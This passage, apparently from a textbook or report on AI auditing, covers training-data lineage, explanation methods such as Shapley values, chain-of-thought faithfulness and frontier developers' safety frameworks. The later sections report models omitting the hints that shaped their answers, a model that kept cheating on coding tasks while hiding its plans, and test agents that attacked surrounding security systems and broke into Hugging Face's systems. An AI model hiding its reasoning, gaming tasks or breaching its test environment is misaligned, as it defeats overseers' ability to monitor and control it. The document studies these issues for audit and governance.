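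Blankvoort and colleagues also developed 242 measures for judging the quality of a summary, including 46 about scraped data. The measures cover whether the summary is clear, complete, consistent, correct, accessible and understandable. A reader can judge most of these qualities from the summary itself, but usually needs the developer's records to check whether it is correct.

California's law on training data, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, when the developer collected them and how it cleaned them. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of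 it. The law has no equivalent of the EU's list of domains. It applies to systems for the public, which it defines to exclude a hospital's medical staff, so it might not apply to a tool such as the triage assistant even in California.

### How training data is collected, and where lineage breaks

The OECD's *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*, published in October 2025, classifies the ways developers obtain training data. It argues that practitioners concentrate on building models and sometimes underestimate how much the method of collection matters. The OECD's outline, reprinted by Price (2025) in *Policy Paper*, separates data that developers collect directly from people and organisations from data they get through third parties, and notes that developers often use several methods at once. The last column of the table below suggests what a lineage record would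 need when the data arrives.

| Method in the OECD's taxonomy | Example | What to record on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Data that users provide or that a service observes | Conversations with a chatbot | The terms in force that day, and whether users could refuse |
| Voluntary donation | Health records given for research | The consent, its purpose and how to withdraw it |
| Commercial licence | A news archive | The contract, its end date and its terms for trained models |
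| Open data | A public set of labelled images | The version, the licence and the download date |
| Scraping | Text copied from websites | The address, the time and any request not to copy |

A developer who fills in the last column on the first day can answer most later questions. Filling it in afterwards is much harder, particularly for scraped data, which often passes through several people or organisations. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Common Crawl, a collection of billions of web pages, became the source of other popular datasets. Google's C4 and OSCAR, from the French research institute Inria, are versions of Common Crawl with duplicates, error messages and some abusive text filtered out. A developer who records only "C4" as a source omits at least two earlier ones, Common Crawl and the original website. If the website's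 owner objects today, the objection does not automatically reach copies made years ago.

EU copyright law lets companies mine publicly available works unless the rightsholder opts out by appropriate means, such as machine-readable metadata. Constantin and colleagues find that the opt-out is hard to enforce because there is no standard way to opt out and developers are secretive. A dated record of the signals on each page would settle many disputes over whether a rightsholder had opted out.

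Licences are another weak point, since one dataset can fall under several legal regimes. A newspaper article may be under copyright and also contain personal data. Social media users own the rights to their posts but license them to the platform under its terms of service. A single "licence" field is therefore not enough. The clinics could license their collection of notes to the hospital, but the hospital still needed a legal basis for using the patients' personal data. Mondaq's *OECD Report on Data Scraping and AI* notes that the enforceability of terms of service varies significantly between countries, so contract terms may not resolve these questions either.

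In the best-known audit of dataset licences, researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators in 2023. They found that more than 70% of licences on popular hosting sites were missing and that error rates exceeded 50%. The sites may have improved since then, but these figures are a good reason to go back to a dataset's creator for the licence instead of copying it from a download page. Models had similar gaps. An earlier study cited by Blankvoort and colleagues analysed 32,111 pages of model documentation on Hugging Face and found that only 44.2% of models had a model card.

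Checking a dataset's contents can reveal problems that no licence would. Constantin and colleagues report that researchers examined CommonPool, a set of images scraped from the web, and found identity documents, CVs and personal information about children. An accurate lineage record would have led an auditor to the source web pages, but finding this material still required looking at the images.

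The origins of synthetic data can be hard to trace, as they were with the hospital's 2,000 notes. The same problem arises in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The developer may never have held the older model's training data, so a complete list of its own sources can still omit most of what shaped the new model. The EU's template partly addresses this by requiring providers to name the models they used. If a model is not on the market, including one of the provider's own, the template calls for a general description of that model's training data, if known, where rightsholders need it or where the provider could otherwise avoid disclosing a source. Developers also have their own reason to track synthetic data, because training on it can degrade a model's performance.

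An undisclosed base model causes the most trouble because every later record then traces back to the wrong model. If the hospital's supplier had fine-tuned someone else's model and sold it under a new name, the hospital would look for known faults under that name and find none. It would also miss any restriction in the original licence, such as a ban on medical use. The EU's requirement to name the model that was modified helps if the supplier is honest. Otherwise, an outsider can compare the two models' behaviour or, with access to the model files, their internal values. A close match may raise strong suspicions, but the supplier's training records would be better evidence.

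*OECD Maps Data Collection Mechanisms Driving AI Training* (Werner, 2025) reports that the OECD's paper attributes developers' reluctance to disclose training datasets to legal risks and competitive pressure. Constantin and colleagues count more than 50 lawsuits by rightsholders against AI developers in countries including the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and India, and a detailed list of sources could help future claimants. A developer might therefore decide it is safer to keep poor records. But poor records also leave it unable to show that it did not use a particular work, or to find the affected models when a supplier withdraws data.

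Full lineage is possible for some models, such as Ai2's OLMo and BigScience's BLOOM, which come with their weights, code and training data. A hospital that built on one of them could itself search the training data for the clinics' notes, but would have to weigh that advantage against how well the model performs at triage.

### Labels and watermarks on content

"Provenance" can also refer more narrowly to facts about a single image, video, recording or document, such as who made it, when, and with what tool. A developer can attach this information as a visible label or as metadata stored with the file. The developer can also embed a watermark, a pattern in the content that software can detect. The OECD recommends such mechanisms where they are technically feasible and refers to the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops specifications for them.

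These tools help people recognise where a piece of content came from after it has left the system, while lineage records document what went into the system. If the hospital used a model to write a leaflet for patients, a watermark could show that a machine had written it, but not whether the clinics' notes were in the model's training data. Even a perfect lineage record for the model would not help a patient recognise an unlabelled copy of the leaflet online as machine-written.

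Content labels are also easier to lose than a hospital's internal records, since anyone who handles a file can change them. The OECD warns that metadata is easy to manipulate and does not prove origin, and that detecting provenance is extremely difficult at the scale and speed of the internet. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a person made the content. Labels that survive can help with lineage, because developers who scrape the web can use them to identify AI-generated text and images and record them as synthetic before training.

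## Explanations of what a system does

Lineage records can show which data went into the triage assistant, but not why it gave the patient with sepsis a rating of 4. The patient may want to know why so that she can challenge the decision. The nurse who accepted the rating needed to know how far to trust it, and an auditor needs to find out what produced it. People use "explainability" for all three needs, although an explanation that satisfies one person may be useless to another.

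| Who asks | What that person needs | A useful answer in the invented hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The reasons for the decision, in a form she can dispute | The assistant suggested 4, mainly because her temperature was normal, and a nurse accepted it |
| Nurse | How to read a rating and when to overrule it | The assistant rates 3% of patients who need an interpreter too low, against 1% of others |
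| Auditor | Evidence of what produced the rating | The note as the assistant received it, the software version, its standing instructions, and a rerun that gives 4 again |

### What the OECD and NIST expect

Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, those who build or operate AI should provide "meaningful information" so that people have a general understanding of AI systems, know when they are dealing with one, can understand outputs that affect them, and can challenge outputs that harm them. They should explain outputs with plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind them, but only "where feasible and useful".

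The OECD AI Principles call for plain information about the factors and logic behind an AI system's output "where feasible and useful". They also call for information that lets people harmed by an output challenge it, and they don't attach the same condition to this, although all the information need only be "appropriate to the context". A bank that can't trace its model's logic should therefore still give a rejected applicant information they can use to challenge the decision.

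The OECD leaves the form of an explanation open, but suggests giving the main or deciding factors, the data or logic, or the reason a similar-looking case ended differently. It also warns that explainability can reduce accuracy, because developers may have to limit a system to the number of variables people can follow. Explainability may also harm privacy or security, and small firms may struggle to afford it. The OECD adds in its due diligence guidance that explanations of automated decisions should cover the logic, main parameters and potential outcomes at a level suited to the average user.

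NIST has a more exact set of principles. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define them for systems that have to provide explanations:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
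- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its makers designed it for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

Explanation accuracy matters most to an auditor, because a false explanation can still be easy to understand. It also differs from decision accuracy. The assistant could give the wrong reason for a correct rating of a patient, or accurately explain how it reached an incorrect one. Phillips and colleagues noted that standard measures existed for decision accuracy, while researchers were still developing them for explanation accuracy.

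### What the EU's AI Act requires

Another hospital that bought the triage assistant would be a deployer under the AI Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's tested accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it, the measures for human oversight and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. "Where applicable", they must also describe technical features that help explain an output. The hospital should therefore learn about the 3% error rate for patients who need an interpreter, but may not learn why the system gave a particular rating.

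The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives affected people their own right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one used for emergency triage or credit scoring, but excludes critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital would have to tell the patient that the assistant suggested a 4, that a nurse accepted it, and what the decision was based on. The wording does not require an account of the model's inner workings.

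The European consumer organisation BEUC called for this right, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the right will have limited effect because it covers only high-risk systems and because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains an equivalent, which takes precedence where it applies. But the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions that software makes alone, so Article 86 could matter most for systems like the triage assistant, where a person accepts or overrules the output.

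It is unclear when people can start to use the right in Article 86. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delay the rules that classify systems as high-risk but do not mention Article 86. The privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the requirements for Annex III systems. Until then, a hospital could argue that its assistant does not count as high-risk.

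The July 2026 amendment to the Act also lets the AI Office order operators of the AI systems it supervises to provide access to those systems and explain them, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. During an inspection, its officials can question staff and record the answers.

### Sharing out a score with Shapley values

Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs that produced it. One common method comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a team's winnings according to what each member adds. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is:

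> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* is a group of inputs that does not include *i*, and the sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. *v(S)* is the model's output when it has only the inputs in *S*, so the last bracket is the change in output when *i* is added. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

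In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model to score loan applications from 0 to 1 and lends at 0.55 or above. For one applicant, the model gives a score of 0.30 with neither income nor debt, 0.50 with income alone, 0.20 with debt alone and 0.60 with both. The two inputs can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
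| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0 |

The shares add up to 0.30, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.60. Debt receives a share of 0, even though it changes the output in both orders. Adding debt to income raises the output from 0.50 to 0.60, which turns a refusal into a loan. Debt alone may be a warning sign, while for a high earner it may indicate a record of repaying.

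An auditor who took "debt: 0" to mean that the model ignores debt would be wrong, even though the bank had done the calculation correctly. If the second input were age, the same zero could be mistaken for proof that the bank did not discriminate.

The auditor should therefore ask for the outputs behind the averages, or for a measure of how the inputs interact. Here the interaction is 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.20, which is the amount the two inputs add jointly, beyond their separate effects. The Shapley method gives half of this to each input, so debt's share of +0.10 cancels its own effect of −0.10.

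The auditor should also ask what "without debt" meant. Most models need a value in every field, so the software fills the gap, perhaps with the average debt or with values from other applicants. The choice of value can change the shares. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, and software often tries only a sample of them. The bank should record the substituted values and the sampling method with each explanation, or nobody will be able to reproduce it.

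### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. To find one for a rejected application, a bank chooses how to measure the distance between two applications and searches for the nearest one that its model would approve. It normally excludes changes the applicant can't make, such as becoming younger.

A bank might subtract twice an applicant's debt from her annual income, both in thousands of euros, and lend if the result is at least 10. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €12,000 gets 30 − 24 = 6, so the bank refuses. It could tell her that she would have got the loan with a debt of €10,000 or an income of €34,000. She can act on this without seeing the model, and an auditor can check it by submitting the changed application to the same version of the model.

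A bank can choose which counterfactual explanation to give a rejected loan applicant. If she would have been accepted with either €2,000 less debt or a different postcode, the bank could mention only the debt. An auditor should therefore test other changes, starting with inputs that ought not to matter. Counterfactuals can also go out of date. If the bank tightens its criteria while the applicant is paying off the €2,000, it may refuse her again.

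### Why language models are harder

Both methods work best when a model has a modest number of separate inputs and outputs a single number, but the triage assistant reads free text. Each word can be kept or deleted, so a 200-word note has 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Sampling makes the calculation possible, but deleting words can also change the meaning of the remaining text, as when "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain".

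Long text is also harder to explain than a single rating like the assistant's. A model that writes a discharge letter produces hundreds of words, so someone has to decide which part to explain, and the wording may differ the next time. The letter may also depend on standing instructions or documents the model looked up, so an attribution that covers only the nurse's note can miss the main cause.

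Counterfactuals remain useful as tests. Suppose an auditor takes the note on the patient with sepsis, replaces the interpreter's phrase "hot and cold all night" with "shaking chills", and finds that the rating changes from 4 to 2. This is good evidence that the wording mattered in her case. But if the smallest change that alters a rating is a comma, the test shows that the assistant is unreliable without giving the patient a reason she could use.

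### Whether written reasoning matches the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. The patient, the nurse and the auditor could all read it. But the model generates this text much as it generates any other, and the text may leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer by adding hints to questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used one version of this test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The model first answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different answer, chosen at random. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning acknowledges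 the hint.

A model's stated reasoning often omits what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites early experiments by Turpin and colleagues, in which cues systematically influenced models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether two models built to reason at length would mention the hints they used. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

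Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. *Lie to Me* also cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, although that study used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

Researchers also dispute what the results mean. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to think of arguments for the professor's answer, and those arguments might then lead the model to give that answer. The written reasoning would be incomplete, but not false. This is a fair distinction for researchers, but an incomplete explanation can still mislead a patient. If "her husband thinks it is flu" lowered her rating, she would need to know that, even if every symptom on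 the assistant's list also affected it.

Hint tests may exaggerate the problem for difficult tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing out its reasoning, but may need to write down the steps of a long calculation. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in July 2025 that models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they needed that reasoning to do the task.

Developers' own researchers have been cautious about relying on written reasoning. Anthropic's team concluded that such reasoning can help people notice bad behaviour but can't rule that behaviour out. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called it a fragile opportunity, because changes in training could make it less informative. For example, OpenAI had reported that March that when it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks,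 the model kept cheating but revealed its plans far less often. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and whether the reasoning on file is the original text or a summary.

The hospital can run its own hint test by adding "the porter thinks this can wait" to 500 old notes and rerunning them. If 40 ratings became less urgent and the assistant's reasoning mentioned the porter in only 10 of those cases, the reasoning would have left out a cause in the other 30. The test would also have revealed a fault in the ratings themselves, which should not depend on the porter's opinion.

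### What a model's internals can show

Researchers can also study the numbers inside a model while it runs. They look for patterns that correspond to concepts such as "fever", then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. They need this second step because a model may contain information that it does not use.

Anthropic's researchers used such methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the approximate sum while another computed the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This illustrates the distinction Phillips and colleagues make between a correct answer and an accurate explanation of how it was produced.

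This kind of work can give an auditor evidence for or against a specific claim about a specific output, but it can't yet support a general finding that a model is safe or fair. Anthropic's team reported satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even for short prompts, the methods captured only part of the computation, and people needed hours to interpret the results. Researchers who find no pattern for "age" in a lending model might have missed it. There is no widely accepted pass mark for auditors to use. A hospital that buys a model without getting its file can't do this work at all.

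### Testing instead of explanation

These weaknesses support the view that auditors should test what a system does and stop asking why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The hospital found the problem with patients who used interpreters by comparing error rates, and an explanation of a single rating would probably not have revealed it. The OECD's warning about accuracy also applies, since a simpler assistant that everyone understood might miss more heart attacks.

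Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, and a capable model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A low average error rate also gives a rejected applicant no grounds to dispute the decision in her own case. The OECD adds that developers need explanations to learn from failures.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further and argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on models simple enough for people to read, because a separate explanation of an opaque model can't match it perfectly. She also disputes that simple models are usually less accurate on data with meaningful, structured fields. Her argument is persuasive for a loan form with ten fields, and a bank that prefers an opaque model should have to show that it performs better. The argument is less helpful for free-text triage notes, which are hard to reduce to a few fields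 without losing information.

Testing could replace most explanations for the nurse, who mainly needs to know how often the assistant is wrong and for which patients. The patient still needs an explanation she can contest, and the auditor can use tests to check it. If the hospital tells her that her normal temperature led to her rating of 4, the auditor can rerun the note with a temperature of 39.5°C. If the rating is still 4, the hospital's explanation was wrong or incomplete.

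## Safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

The hospital's 2% limit for its triage assistant was a conditional rule, because exceeding it triggered a switch-off. Frontier developers' safety frameworks set conditional rules for much larger harms. If a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

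Frontier AI developers have to estimate a model's danger by testing what it could do, because they can't wait for catastrophes and count them the way a hospital can count its errors.

### From threshold to decision

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make severe harm more likely. OpenAI sets thresholds at two levels. A model at the High level makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

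OpenAI first runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. If the scores pass a level set in advance, or the results are unclear, experts may investigate further. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a way to make it perform better.

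OpenAI's safeguards must address misuse of the model, theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and harmful actions the model might take without being asked. Staff describe the safeguards and their effectiveness in a report to the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

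The other two leading frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" intended to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Once a model reaches that level, the company's staff must also write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

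| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
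| Main consequence of crossing one | Keep or strengthen named protections and publish an analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level | A risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels, and a recommended level of security |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | "The appropriate governance function" |

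The frameworks differ most on cybersecurity. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds and Google DeepMind has one, but Anthropic's policy has none. If Anthropic had built a model whose only dangerous skill was hacking, its policy would not have required the company to classify that skill.

### How OpenAI classified Astra as Critical

In 2026, OpenAI classified the cybersecurity skills of GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first such classification under its framework. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

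OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

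This is strong evidence of skill, but it is unclear whether Astra met the threshold as written. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI's summary also describes a model that works without a person guiding each step, which is a slightly easier test than working without human intervention. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, which brought delays and restrictions, but the threshold's loose wording could also have supported the opposite decision.

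OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the rest. It did not publish the minimum refusal rate it required for release.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, as OpenAI's agents had done when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during an earlier test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. How strong this evidence is for Astra depends on the number of tests. By the calculation used earlier for audit samples, 20 tests without an attempt would rule out only failure rates above 14%.

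OpenAI's compliance with its own rule on development is the hardest step to check. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical cyber level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

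OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also now requires a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, and that this monitoring increases the computing power needed by about 20%.

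Whether this amounted to the required halt depends on when OpenAI had enough evidence to treat Astra as Critical, when it specified the new standard, and what training it did in between. OpenAI could argue that being unable to rule out the Critical level did not trigger the rule. But its framework also calls for extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach that level. An auditor would need the training logs and dated evaluation results to decide.

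| Step | What OpenAI has published | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Both conditions, in 2025 and again in 2026 | That the wording hardly changed |
| Evaluation | Test scores and a description of the expert-led attacks | Some of it: researchers with the same access could repeat public tests, and software makers could confirm the flaws reported to them |
| Safeguards | Refusal rates, test results and an outline of the monitoring | Some of it, by trying to get round the safeguards on the released model |
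| Halt in development | The length of one pause and the date of one restart | Very little without OpenAI's logs |
| Decision | The conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient for release | Not the advisory group's reasons, although employees may ask for a summary |

OpenAI promised that Astra's system card would give more detail on its tests. A system card can supply information missing from the evaluation and safeguard rows, but it is still the company's own account.

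### Terms that leave the judgement to the company

The word "many" in OpenAI's threshold is fairly precise compared with the wording typical of these documents. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies to a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Two auditors could read the same test results and disagree about whether the uplift is "sufficient", the attacks are "high impact" or the scale of harm is "severe". Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing.

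Google DeepMind's framework also does not name the body that accepts the risk. Its governance section is a single paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities, which the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. An auditor therefore has to ask Google DeepMind who should approve a release before checking that they did.

Even with more exact wording, an auditor would have no clear finding to compare with the threshold when test results are ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time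 they finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, which is sensible.

Competitors' conduct can also change what a framework requires. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the reduction publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk, and reported that experts were divided over the new framework. Google DeepMind may likewise count a release as adding little risk if similar models with weak safeguards are already public. An auditor checking either decision would need reliable information about a rival's safeguards, which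 the rival has no duty to provide.

### When the company rewrites the criteria

A hospital certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can change its own limits but not the standard, whereas a frontier developer can change its whole safety framework. Anthropic's policy, for example, has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

Some revisions followed a failure to comply. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of its framework extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also shows that a company can loosen a precise commitment after breaking it.

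In May 2025 Anthropic dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard for more dangerous models, and put the standard into effect the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger lay elsewhere.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. Until February 2026, a model reached the first such threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. This sequence does not prove a motive, and Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although the model had not reached the threshold. But Anthropic no longer has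 to write a full case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model crosses the old threshold.

The remaining threshold is met by either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research. Anthropic illustrates the doubling by supposing that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective computing power. At double the pace, two years of progress would fit into one, giving 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

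In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI could be speeding up research dramatically without crossing this part of the threshold. For example, if AI tools would have raised the yearly gain from 9 times to 81 times, but a shortage of chips held it at 9, the doubling would not have occurred. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration. It admits that this has been difficult to define.

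The definition also affects when Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report. It must do so only if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions, so changing the threshold changes which reports can require review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review.

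### The commitment to pause

The most disputed change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 removed Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). That commitment had required Anthropic to stop if it could not provide the safeguards.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but the thresholds were ambiguous and politicians were more interested in competitiveness. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a report in which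 RAND, a US research organisation, found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will still delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model and it can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In both cases, Anthropic decides whether the evidence is good enough. It says it may also pause in other circumstances, but does not promise to.

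In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and pausing would have been a credible warning to others. A report that calls the risk too high and then justifies a release would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments and cite Anthropic as the excuse.

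But Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. A footnote in the old policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could have been very expensive. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

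Anthropic's new policy is easier to audit than the old one, but compliance with it is weaker evidence of safety. The old policy never quantified "acceptable levels" of risk, so an auditor would have struggled to prove a breach. The new one requires a risk report every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old at publication, and at least 200 employees must have full access to it. Anthropic also commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not cover substantive outcomes, so Anthropic could pass it even after releasing a model that the reviewer considered dangerous.

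Williams and Freund suggest promises Anthropic could have made without waiting for its rivals, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Both would be easy to keep and audit.

### The EU code as a common template

The EU gives developers a common structure for their frameworks in the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as having systemic risk. Its ten commitments cover the framework itself, the identification and analysis of risks, the decision whether to accept them, safety and security measures, reports on each model, internal responsibilities, serious incidents and record-keeping.

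Every signatory to the code has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. It must divide each risk into measurable tiers, state which tiers it would accept and explain why, so each developer still proposes its own limits. It gives the framework and the model reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public may get only summaries.

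Its influence is visible in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that addresses specific regulatory obligations. The document has sections on risk identification, analysis and acceptance, and it sets tiers for the same four risks. These include harmful manipulation, even though OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. An auditor should establish at the start which document supplies the criteria, because a company might satisfy one and breach the other.

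By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does.

### How many frameworks exist, and how graders score them

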